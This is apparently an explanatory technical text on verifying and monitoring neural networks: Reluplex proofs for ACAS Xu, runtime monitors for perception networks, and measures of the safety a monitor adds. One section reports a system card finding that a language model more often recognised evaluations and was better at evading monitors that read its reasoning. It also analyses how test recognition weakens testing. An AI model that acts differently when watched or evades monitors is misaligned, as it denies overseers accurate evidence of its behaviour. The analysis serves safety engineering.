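Formal verification treats a network as a set of equations and searches for any input that would break a stated rule. The best-known early example involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had calculated the best advice for a large number of encounters and stored the results in a table of about 2 gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks, each with 300 units between its inputs and outputs, to reproduce the table.

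Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both. The system chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on the time until the aircraft are at the same height and the previous advice. The network produces a score for each of five options: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

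*Reluplex* (2017) presents the solver that checked these networks. One property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone, with both moving at more than 950 feet per second. The solver proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in about eight hours of computing. It found an input that violated another property in the network concerned, and it ran out of time on a third property.

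The difficulty comes from the network's units. Each applies a function called a ReLU, which leaves the unit's weighted sum unchanged if it is positive (the unit is "on") and replaces it with zero if it is negative (the unit is "off"). If each unit were fixed as on or off, the problem would reduce to linear equations and inequalities, which the standard simplex algorithm solves easily. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main limit on the method.

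A network with two units shows how the search works. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, let the units compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and let the output be a + b. We want to prove that the output never reaches 1.1, so the solver looks for a counterexample. It first lets a and b be any non-negative numbers and might try x = 0.5, a = 1.1 and b = 0. These values give an output of 1.1, but a should be max(0, 0.5) = 0.5. The solver corrects a, which makes the output too small, so it changes another value and checks again. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex allows a unit's input and output to be inconsistent temporarily and repairs them as it proceeds. If the repairs to one unit keep failing, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. Here neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for every x in the range.

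Reluplex saves time because it often doesn't have to split most of the units. *DeepSafe* (2017) calls the procedure sound and complete, which means that any property it reports as proved does hold, and that with enough time it will always find either a proof or a counterexample. The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but the program used faster, rounded arithmetic. The guarantee also covers only the network. If the drone's sensors report the wrong distance, the proof still holds for the distance they reported, but the aircraft may collide.

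Engineers could write these properties because every input was a physical quantity with a unit and every output was a manoeuvre with a known meaning. The table also gave them an independent source of correct answers. Image networks have neither advantage, so their verifiers usually check robustness instead. They start from a photograph with a known label and try to prove that the network's answer stays the same if each pixel changes by no more than a small amount. They can do this without defining a pedestrian, but the proof covers only images very close to the chosen photograph.

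Later tools can handle much larger networks than Reluplex could. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, has included image networks with millions of weights, including one in 2023 with about 138 million. The properties checked on these networks concern small changes to given images, and a tool that succeeds on one property may run out of time on another that allows slightly larger changes.

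### Scale and specification

Language models are far larger. Huang, Ruan and colleagues wrote in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) that these models commonly had more than 10 billion weights. They expected verification methods that work from the weights to perform poorly at this scale and recommended research on black-box methods. The largest models have since grown well beyond that size. Language models also multiply activations by one another, so fixing which neurons are on or off does not reduce the network to linear equations. A proof about a 500-token response would have to cover 500 runs of the network and the random sampling of tokens between them.

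A language model draws each token at random, and the softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the operator excludes unlikely tokens, the model can therefore write any sequence within the length limit. The property to verify must then limit the probability that the model writes a certain sentence, since it cannot rule the sentence out.

Faster computers and better algorithms might overcome these problems, but they would not supply a specification. A verifier for the maintenance adviser would need a formula for the set of questions about reusing a seal and another for the set of dangerous answers. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, observe that certification traditionally requires a complete and correct specification before operation, and that AI systems in open surroundings do not meet this condition. For emergency braking, they suggest a requirement on the whole car that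 braking from any state in a known safe set must keep the car within that set. An engineer can define the set using speeds and distances, without describing pixels, but nobody has a comparable set for a person reading advice.

Some narrow properties of text are easy to write down. For example, every torque value in the adviser's answer should match the manual entry for the aircraft. No current tool could prove that a large language model will do this for every prompt, but a short program can check the values in each answer before the technician sees it. A monitor can therefore enforce a specification that developers cannot verify in advance, provided it can extract the value and identify the right entry. In aviation, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses current verification methods together with run-time assurance,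 and recommends further research on real-time monitoring.

### One correct answer is weak evidence

Test scores for language models usually give the share of questions a model answers correctly on one try. A score of 97% could come from a model that always fails on the same 3% of questions, or from one that has a 3% chance of failing on any question. If testers ask each question four times, the first model answers 97% of the questions correctly all four times, while the second does so for about 89% (0.97⁴). Developers can find where the first model fails and exclude those cases from its operational design domain, but the second can fail on a question it answered correctly in testing.

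*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this consistency in 18 models. Its 544 prompts set tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form families of four, each with an original question and close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Yet in every family, each of the five could produce a correct answer within four attempts, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably.

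These figures probably overstate how often the models fail on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. Pictures also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a text-only model might do better. Even so, a company that tests each prompt once will overestimate how dependable its model is. It should run each prompt several times and vary the wording, but it cannot count the repetitions as independent trials in the 3/p formula.

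### Models that recognise a test

Every calculation so far assumes that the model behaves in use as it did in testing. Zvi Mowshowitz's "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card" (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's findings that its new model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Signs of awareness make a model's good results harder to trust, though they do not prove that it behaves better because of the test.

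A perception network cannot recognise a test and adjust its behaviour, though it may do better on a test track because the light is good and the road markings are fresh. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and made the cars run more cleanly during them, but engineers had written that code deliberately, and investigators could find it. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to, because its training text includes many descriptions of how people test AI.

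The effect on the number of trials can be large. Suppose a model recognises a share d of its tests and never misbehaves in those. Only the remaining tests can reveal a failure, so the number of trials rises to

n ≈ 3 / (p × r × (1 − d)),

where r is again the judge's recall. For a limit of one harmful response in a million, the company would need this many responses without an alarm:

| Judge's recall | No tests recognised | Half recognised | 90% recognised |
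|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 million | 6 million | 30 million |
| 50% | 6 million | 12 million | 60 million |
| 10% | 30 million | 60 million | 300 million |

If the model recognises every test, no number of tests is enough. In practice nobody knows d, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by using prompts from real conversations, although they usually have to invent tests of rare and dangerous situations. A runtime monitor has the advantage of checking the model's behaviour in use. But developers also estimate the monitor's recall in tests, and their estimate will be too high if the model hides its misbehaviour better in use than in tests.

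## Building a runtime monitor for a perception network

A monitor in a moving car cannot compare the network's answer with the correct one, because nobody labels the images as they arrive. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four ways a detector can be wrong: it can miss an object, report one that isn't there, misclassify an object, or get its size wrong. The monitor has to infer these errors from indirect signs, such as low confidence, unusual activity inside the network, or a conflict with earlier images or another sensor.

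Much of the research aims to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data the model was trained on. A model can be right about an unfamiliar input or wrong about a familiar one, but a monitor can calculate how familiar an input is.

### Output confidence and ensembles

The simplest grey-box monitor, a threshold on the highest output probability, needs no training data and almost no computing time. It fails when the network gives a wrong answer a high probability, which happens often with unfamiliar images. For their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network could only classify each picture as a digit, and for about 4,000 of them its highest probability was at least 0.95.

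The softmax formula helps explain this. If an odd image activates the last layers twice as strongly, the scores in the earlier toy example might double from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0. The top class's probability then rises from 0.67 to 0.87, although the network has no better evidence. Training rewards high confidence on the training images and does not teach the network to be less confident on other images.

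Raising the temperature can correct some of this. At T = 3, a threshold of 0.6 rejected much of the clothing images in the tutorial's test and still accepted the digits. A method called ODIN also changes each image very slightly in the direction that raises its top score, which tends to raise the score more for normal images than for unfamiliar ones. Finding that direction requires the network's gradients, so the output probabilities alone are not enough.

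An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task. The monitor runs them all on each image and raises an alarm when they disagree. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network by running it several times on each image, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and measuring how much the answers vary. Both methods take longer than a single run. If one run takes 30 milliseconds, five runs on the same processor take 150, which is too slow for a camera that delivers a new image every 100.

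*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) says that the members of an ensemble should be good, independent and sufficiently numerous. Independence is the hardest of these to achieve, since all the members may miss the same backlit pedestrian. The survey also finds that practical approximations of a network's uncertainty are still either too slow or too unreliable for safety-critical systems.

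### Distance from the training data

A white-box monitor can look for unfamiliar inputs before the last layer turns them into probabilities. The builder runs the training images through the trained network and records the activations at a chosen layer. For each neuron, the builder could calculate the mean and standard deviation and raise an alarm when a new value is more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the values follow a normal distribution, 99.7% of them fall within three standard deviations of the mean.

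This check treats every neuron separately. Suppose two neurons both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The activations (2, 2) and (2, −2) both pass, but the training data contain almost nothing like (2, −2). The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

d_c(x)² = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here f(x) is the vector of activations for image x, μ_c is the mean vector for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of neurons varies together. In the example, the distance is about 2.1 for (2, 2) and about 8.9 for (2, −2).

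Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculated a separate mean for each class but one covariance matrix for all of them. Their monitor finds the nearest class mean and raises an alarm if even that one is too far away. They tested it on a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. All the monitors had thresholds that accepted 95% of the normal images:

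| Monitor | House numbers detected |
|---|---|
| Highest output probability | 32% |
| ODIN | 87% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last hidden layer | 55% |
| The same, with a small change to each image | 92% |
| The same, with several layers combined | 96% |

Much of the success comes from the additions to the basic distance. House numbers also look very different from animals and vehicles, so telling them apart is easier than finding an unusual pedestrian among ordinary ones.

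The basic calculation takes little compute. For a layer of 512 neurons, the matrix has 512² = 262,144 entries, and each distance takes roughly that many multiplications, far fewer than a typical image network needs. Changing the image first takes more compute because it requires further passes through the network.

The method can fail when the activations do not follow the assumed distribution. The tutorial recommends Chebyshev's inequality as a more cautious basis for thresholds, since it holds for any distribution with a finite variance. It guarantees only that at most about 11% of a neuron's values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. A builder who assumes a normal distribution and expects 0.3% of values to lie that far out could get many more false alarms.

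*Mahalanobis++* (2025) identifies another weakness. The distance often depends strongly on the length of the activation vector, so an unfamiliar image that activates the layer only weakly can pass as normal. The remedy is to scale all vectors to the same length before calculating the means and the covariance. In the paper's experiments, this consistently improved detection across network types, training methods and sets of unfamiliar images.

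### Boxes around the activations

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes a monitor that records the lowest and highest value each neuron takes on the training images that the network classified correctly. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. This method avoids assumptions about the distribution.

Suppose the monitor watches three neurons, and the network has correctly recognised a pedestrian in three training images:

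| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training image A | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Training image B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Training image C | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Pedestrian box | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.9 to 1.4 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| New image | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The network also labels the new image "pedestrian". The values of the first two neurons are within their ranges, but 1.7 is well above 0.8, so the monitor rejects the label.

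The method keeps a separate box for each output class, and the monitor checks a new vector only against the box for the class the network predicted. Suppose the box for cyclists runs from 0.9 to 1.3, from 0.2 to 0.6 and from 0.5 to 0.9. A single box around both classes would accept the vector (0.8, 0.7, 0.7), but the separate boxes for pedestrians and cyclists both exclude it. Separate boxes require a network that chooses from a fixed list of classes, and enough correct training examples of each class.

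A single box around all of a class's vectors can include empty space. For example, pedestrians seen from the front and from the side might produce two groups of activations with a gap between them. Henzinger and colleagues therefore use a clustering algorithm to divide each class's vectors into groups, and draw a box around each group. The monitor accepts the label if the new vector lies in any of that class's boxes.

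The monitor stores two numbers per neuron for each box, regardless of the number of training images, and checking a vector takes at most two comparisons per neuron. On a laptop, it checked 10,000 digit images at four layers in about two seconds. The team also tried octagons, which fit the data more tightly because they add limits on pairs of neurons. Octagons at one layer took 121 seconds, detected fewer unfamiliar digits than boxes at four layers and raised more false alarms. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, also chose boxes because they take little memory to store and little computation to build and query.

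However, a box doesn't capture correlations between values. The vector (0.4, 1.4, 0.8) lies inside the pedestrian box, although no training image had all three values high at once. A single odd training image can also stretch a box far beyond the values from the other images.

False alarms become more likely as the number of neurons grows. If each of 84 neurons had a 0.1% chance of leaving its range on a normal image, independently of the others, about 8% of normal images would cause an alarm. The tutorial describes a variant by Hashemi and colleagues that allows a set number of neurons to leave their ranges before it raises an alarm. With two allowed, the false alarm rate in this example would fall below one in 10,000, but the variant would miss an unfamiliar image that pushes only one or two neurons out of range.

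Boxes can also make formal verification easier. A verifier can take the box at one layer and try to prove that no activation vector inside it makes the remaining layers produce an unsafe output, without analysing the whole network. The monitor then checks during operation that each vector is inside the box. This avoids describing all possible images in a formula. But the proof does not cover the earlier layers, which could turn an image of a pedestrian into activations typical of an empty road.

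### Stored on/off patterns

A network with ReLU units allows a coarser summary, because each unit is either on or off. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) records these states as a string of ones and zeros. For each class, the monitor stores the strings from all correctly classified training images. In operation, it raises an alarm if a new image's string is not in the set for the predicted class.

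An exact match is often too strict, so the monitor can also accept strings that differ from a stored one in a few places. The number of differing places is called the Hamming distance. If the monitor has stored 001, allowing a distance of 1 means it also accepts 101, 011 and 000. With 40 neurons, each stored string has 40 neighbours at distance 1 and another 780 at distance 2.

The team tested this on a digit network that misclassified 1.19% of its validation images. The last column of the table follows from that error rate and the other two columns:

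| Permitted distance | Images that caused an alarm | Alarms where the network was wrong | Network's errors that caused an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

As the permitted distance grows, each alarm becomes more informative, but the monitor misses more of the errors. The 2018 paper argues that such a monitor is easier to certify than a statistical one, because an alarm proves that the pattern was absent from the training data. This is true, but at a distance of 2 the network was right in about two thirds of the cases that caused an alarm. The absence of an alarm also guarantees little, since 84% of the errors caused none.

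The team stored the strings in binary decision diagrams, which represent large sets of strings compactly. Checking a string is fast, but building the diagram becomes impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, they suggest watching only the neurons that most influence the predicted class. When Henzinger and colleagues tried the method on a layer of 84 neurons, it ran out of memory on a machine with 8 gigabytes. A later team avoided the diagrams by storing the strings as ordinary arrays and comparing them in parallel on a graphics processor.

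On/off patterns also don't record how strongly a neuron is active, so values of 0.1 and 10 count as the same. Cheng's *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses two bits per neuron to distinguish four ranges of values. A robust version of the monitor also stores the patterns that small, bounded changes to a training case could produce, so that such changes alone do not set off an alarm.

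### Consistency over time and between sensors

A monitor can also check whether the network's outputs make sense together. At ten images a second, a pedestrian walking at 2 metres per second moves 0.2 metres between images. If the reported position jumps by 3 metres, the pedestrian would have to be moving at 30 metres per second, so the network has probably made a mistake. Ferreira and colleagues describe work by Kang and colleagues that looks for flickering, where an object disappears and then reappears a few images later. Another method divides the image into regions and records the sizes of objects in each region across the training data. It then raises an alarm if a pedestrian is much too large for that part of the scene.

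These checks don't need access to the network's activations and usually need little computing, though some slow down in crowded scenes. They miss consistent errors. If the network never detects a pedestrian against a low sun, its output doesn't flicker, so the checks have no inconsistency to detect.

A second sensor can reveal such an error. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may show a solid object where the network reports an empty road. Researchers have also compared the detections from two cameras, but sun glare can blind both at once. Comparisons between sensors work best for position and shape. A distance measurement can show that something is standing by the road, but not what is printed on a traffic sign.

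All these monitors judge the network's output, while the hazard concerns the whole vehicle. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, instead forecast whether the vehicle is about to break a safety requirement. One of their examples is an aircraft that taxies by camera and must stay within 5 metres of the centreline. They define a safety measure

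y = |distance from the centreline| − 5 metres,

which is negative while the aircraft is within the limit. A second neural network reads the camera network's recent outputs, the recent values of y, and conditions such as cloud cover. It predicts a range of possible values of y for the next three seconds, and the monitor raises an alarm if a chosen upper estimate reaches zero.

They trained and tested four forecasting networks on 1,996 simulated taxi runs. With the best network, the monitor predicted 98.5% of the violations when it used the middle estimate, and 99.3% of its alarms were correct. When it used a more cautious estimate, which the true value should exceed only once in 200 times, it caught practically all violations, and 92.4% of its alarms were correct. A second requirement limited the aircraft's heading error to 5 degrees. Using the cautious estimate, the monitor caught 93% of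 violations of this requirement, but only 31% of its alarms were correct.

The good result for distance may partly reflect how the aircraft failed. In many runs, it followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real one, and a violation that has already begun is easy to forecast. The monitor also needs the aircraft's true distance from the centreline, which the study calculates from position data. On a real aircraft, this distance would have to come from a source that does not rely on the camera network.

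### Layers, margins, calibration and delay

The builder of a white-box monitor has to choose which layer to read. Layers near the output tend to give similar activations for images of the same class, which suits a method with one box or mean per class. Earlier layers retain more image detail, such as noise and texture, and Lee and colleagues often detected unfamiliar images better there. A monitor can also read several layers and raise an alarm if the activations in any of them are unusual, but this takes more computing and causes more false alarms. In the digit tests of Henzinger and colleagues, the last hidden layer was enough when the network had learned most of the digits, but combining layers helped when it had learned only a few. Ferreira and colleagues found no general guideline, so builders have to compare layers on their own network and data.

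The margin around a box should depend on how false alarms arise. If normal images often fall just outside the box, it is too tight and the builder can enlarge it. For example, enlarging the 0.5–0.8 range by 10% about its centre gives 0.485–0.815, which admits 0.81 but still excludes 1.7. If normal images fall far outside, the training data probably lack that kind of scene, and collecting more data is better than enlarging the box. Henzinger and colleagues enlarged the boxes by 10% in their tests on traffic signs, where they had fewer than 1,000 training images per class.

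Builders should set the margin using images that are separate from the training images and represent the conditions of use. A box accepts every image it was made from, so on the training images it would appear to have no false alarms. Successive images from one drive are nearly identical, so each drive should go entirely into either the training set or the calibration set. The usual research threshold, which accepts 95% of normal images, would be far too strict for most cars, because at ten images a second it would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average.

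The builder can use normal images to set the monitor's false alarm rate, but needs unfamiliar or difficult examples to learn what it will detect. A monitor tuned on fog may do worse on snow. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, suggest testing monitors on artificially altered data, then keeping logs in service and recalibrating at set intervals. The logs can also reveal failures that the monitor missed.

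The tolerable delay depends on the vehicle. In the braking example from the hazard analysis, the car had 6 metres to spare at 50 km/h. A consistency check that waits 0.3 seconds for more images uses 4.2 of those metres. The monitor's computing time also counts, because its result has to arrive before the controller acts on the network's output. Sharifi and colleagues cite a limit of 10 milliseconds per planning and control cycle in a competition for driverless racing cars. Their best forecaster took about 2 milliseconds. A longer forecast would give the vehicle more time to react, but accuracy generally fell when they extended the forecast from 3 to 12 seconds.

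### Matching monitors to safety concerns

Some monitors examine the image before the network processes it. Conventional image processing can detect water drops on the lens or poor lighting. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them, can detect less obvious changes, because it tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly. Neither method depends on the monitored network, so a supplier can replace the network without rebuilding the monitor. But the network may still make errors on images that the autoencoder rebuilds well.

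Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, reviewed 16 methods and rated three groups of monitors against three concerns. Generalisation errors are mistakes on inputs similar to the training data, and adversarial attacks are deliberate changes to an input that make the network fail. More ticks mean that the group addresses the concern better:

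| What the monitor reads | Generalisation errors | Out-of-distribution errors | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Internal activations | ✓✓ | ✓✓✓ | ✓✓ |
| Outputs | ✓ | ✓✓ | ✓ |

The ratings summarise published work and do not come from a common test. Monitors that use internal activations rate higher, but a car maker that buys its network from a supplier may be unable to read those activations. The ratings also show why a builder should start from the hazard analysis. If the main danger is ordinary pedestrians whom the network sometimes misses, a monitor that does well on strange images may help little.

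Direct comparisons have not shown that any one method is clearly best. Ferreira and colleagues report that researchers evaluate monitors in different ways and get conflicting results. In an earlier study by Ferreira and others, several methods performed unsatisfactorily, although they had done well in the papers that introduced them. According to the survey, methods based on softmax confidence have shown promise in detecting unfamiliar and manipulated images but seem to do worse at detecting the network's actual errors.

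Both surveys recommend combining monitors that look for different signs. One team used four monitors for an aircraft that taxies by itself, drawing on several sensors, conventional image processing and input reconstruction. But each added monitor can bring its own false alarms. If three monitors each raise a false alarm on 1% of normal images, independently of one another, about 3% of normal images will trigger at least one of them. A combination may also add nothing. Henzinger and colleagues combined their boxes with a softmax threshold and could not improve on the better of the two.

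## Measuring how much safety a monitor adds

A monitor that detects most of a network's errors may still add little safety, because some errors are harmless and some alarms come too late. It can also make the system useless by raising alarms constantly. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that compare the whole system with and without its monitor. Safety gain is the harm the monitor prevents, residual hazard is the harm it fails to prevent, and availability cost is the useful output it blocks.

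### Safety return and mission return

The measures build on two scores. A safety reward rates how safe the situation is at one moment, and engineers derive it from the hazard analysis. It might be −1 while a car is hitting a pedestrian and 0 at all other times. A mission reward rates progress on the task, for example 1 while the car is moving and 0 while it stands still. The safety return of a prediction is the sum of the safety rewards from the next moment to the end of the run. The mission return is the same sum for mission rewards. Averaged over the test inputs, the three measures are:

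Safety gain = safety return with the monitor − safety return without it

Residual hazard = safety return of a perfect network − safety return with the monitor

Availability cost = mission return without the monitor − mission return with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the network on its own.

Engineers can seldom calculate everything that would follow from a prediction, so they approximate the returns. The simplest approximation treats all errors alike. The safety return is 0 if the network is wrong and the monitor stays silent, and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 if the network is right and the monitor raises an alarm, and 1 otherwise. The measures then reduce to counting. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 responses, 50 of them unsafe, and a monitor catches 40 of these but also blocks 10% of the safe ones:

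| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe responses | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The safety gain is 40 / 1,000 = 0.04, the residual hazard is 10 / 1,000 = 0.01, and the availability cost is 95 / 1,000 = 0.095. About 30% of the alarms are correct (40 of 135). The monitor's recall is the safety gain divided by the total hazard, or 0.04 / 0.05 = 80%. Its false alarm rate is the availability cost divided by the share of safe responses, or 0.095 / 0.95 = 10%.

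No single measure is enough. As *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out, a monitor that warns about every input makes a network safe but ruins its performance. Here, such a monitor would have no residual hazard and an availability cost of 0.95.

Other researchers have since adopted the measures, including for a car's perception system in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025). Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied the counting version to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. The team added a check that the aircraft was within its permitted approach path, a check of image properties such as brightness, and a box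 monitor on the network's activations:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Approach path | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Box monitor | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

The box monitor prevented almost as many errors as either of the others, while rejecting less than half as many of the images that the network had handled correctly. Together, the monitors stopped 48% of the errors but rejected 39% of the correctly handled images. Dario and colleagues consider the resulting availability too low for a safety-critical system.

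They also tested the monitors on images with added noise, blur and fog. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The check of image properties left no residual hazard because it rejected every image, including the 18.4% the network got right. The box monitor caught few of these errors, with a safety gain of only 0.047.

### Counting accidents instead of errors

Counting errors ignores how serious they are. A car that reads a 30 sign as a 20 sign is in less danger than one that reads a stop sign as a 30 sign. Counting also ignores what happens after an alarm. Guerin and colleagues examined both effects in a driving simulator. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while faults such as smoke, sun flare or noise disturbed the camera images. The monitor checked the contrast of each image and looked for objects that appeared implausibly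 suddenly. Any alarm stopped the car at once. The team calculated the measures in two ways:

| What they counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On single images, the monitor caught about three quarters of the errors with few false alarms. But 15% of the runs would have ended in an accident without it, and it prevented only half of these accidents. It also reduced the car's driving time by 80%, because a single false alarm ended the run. A run lasted up to 220 images, so if false alarms were independent, even a rate of a few percent per image would make at least one almost certain in a full-length run.

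A false alarm can also make the system less safe. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) studies a drone that must find a landing place in a city. A network labels the roads, buildings, cars and plants in a picture taken from about 50 metres up, and a program ranks the possible landing spots. The monitor then examines the top-ranked spot at full resolution and rejects it if it finds a road, car or building there. If the monitor rejects every spot, the drone opens a parachute where it is. The safety gain is the hazard score of the spot the drone would have chosen without the monitor, minus the score of the spot it chose with the monitor.

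On images with shifted pixels, the basic monitor rejected 70% of the unsafe landing spots and 14% of the safe ones, for a safety gain of 0.134. A more cautious version rejected 82% of the unsafe spots but also 27% of the safe ones, and its safety gain was 0.053. Rejecting a safe spot could force the drone to land on a worse one or use its parachute. The cautious version also added 42 seconds of computing per image, compared with about 2 for the basic monitor.

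The same could happen with the maintenance adviser. If a monitor blocks a correct answer about releasing hydraulic pressure, the technician may rely on memory instead.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Researchers often score monitors on how well they recognise unfamiliar inputs, although a monitor's purpose is to catch the network's errors. Guerin, Delmas and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested whether monitors that do the first well also do the second well. They used three collections of small images as familiar data and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets, three with new kinds of object, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three with adversarial attacks. Testing two networks on each pairing gave 54 test cases.

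They began by simulating a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they could do because they knew where each image came from. It raised an alarm on every unfamiliar image and on no familiar one. This detector should have done best on new objects, because a network is always wrong about a kind of object it has no label for. Even with new objects, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the cases, and all the errors it missed were on familiar images. It missed more on altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

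The gap could be much wider in real use, where unfamiliar inputs may be rare. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images, of which 10 show unknown objects, and gets all 10 of those and 5% of the other 990 wrong. It makes about 60 errors, and the perfect detector catches only the 10 from unknown objects.

The team then compared six real monitors. The box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues had the highest recall for the network's errors but not for unfamiliar images, so an engineer who relied on the usual tests could reject the monitor that catches the most errors. The team also found that building the boxes only from correctly classified training images, as Henzinger and colleagues did, raised average recall from 0.75 to 0.77 compared with using all the training images. The share of alarms that were right stayed at 0.68.

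Ferreira and colleagues also want engineers to judge monitors by the errors they detect. They still recommend testing monitors on every threat the safety analysis identifies, such as fog or a faulty sensor.

### Rare harms and the choice of threshold

In the worked example, one response in 20 was unsafe. If only one in 10,000 were unsafe, a million responses would include 100 unsafe ones. A monitor that still caught 80% of unsafe responses and blocked 10% of safe ones would catch 80 of these and block 99,990 safe responses. Only about one alarm in 1,250 would be correct, because there would be 9,999 safe responses for each unsafe one instead of 19. The safety gain would fall to 0.00008, and the availability cost would rise slightly to 0.09999.

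At a minute per alarm, a person would need about 1,670 hours, or roughly a working year, to check them all and find 80 unsafe responses. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99.9% of the time, so the company cannot tell from reviewers' accuracy whether they are still paying attention. It could find out by mixing in responses it already knows are unsafe.

For half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the monitor could block only 80 of the 999,900 safe responses, a false alarm rate of 0.008%. To confirm a rate that low by the 3/p formula, the company would need to test the monitor on about 37,500 safe responses without a single false alarm.

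Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more unsafe responses through. These invented figures show the trade-off for the same million responses:

| Threshold | Unsafe responses caught | Safe responses blocked | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 1,000 | 1 in 21 |
| Medium | 80 | 99,990 | 1 in 1,251 |
| Low | 95 | 299,970 | 1 in 3,159 |

Moving from the high threshold to the medium one catches 30 more unsafe responses and blocks about 99,000 more safe ones, or about 3,300 for each extra unsafe response caught. This is worthwhile only if one unsafe response does more harm than blocking 3,300 safe ones. Moving from the medium threshold to the low one blocks about 13,300 more safe responses for each extra unsafe response caught. An airline might accept that to catch a wrong torque for the hinge of a control surface, but not for a reading lamp. It could set a separate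 threshold for each hazard, provided the monitor can identify which hazard a response concerns.

In their study of unfamiliar inputs, Guerin and colleagues left open how to choose the threshold. For monitors that needed one, they used the value with the best F1 score, which gives equal weight to recall and the share of alarms that are right. This is convenient for comparing monitors, but the score doesn't account for how much harm an error does. The threshold with the best F1 score also depends on how common errors are in the test data. If half the test responses are unsafe, the resulting threshold will usually be too low for a service where unsafe responses are rare.

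### Errors in the safety labels

Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which outputs were wrong. In a synthetic image, the position of the runway is known exactly. With text, a person or another language model usually has to decide whether a response was unsafe, and any mistakes they make affect every measure of the monitor.

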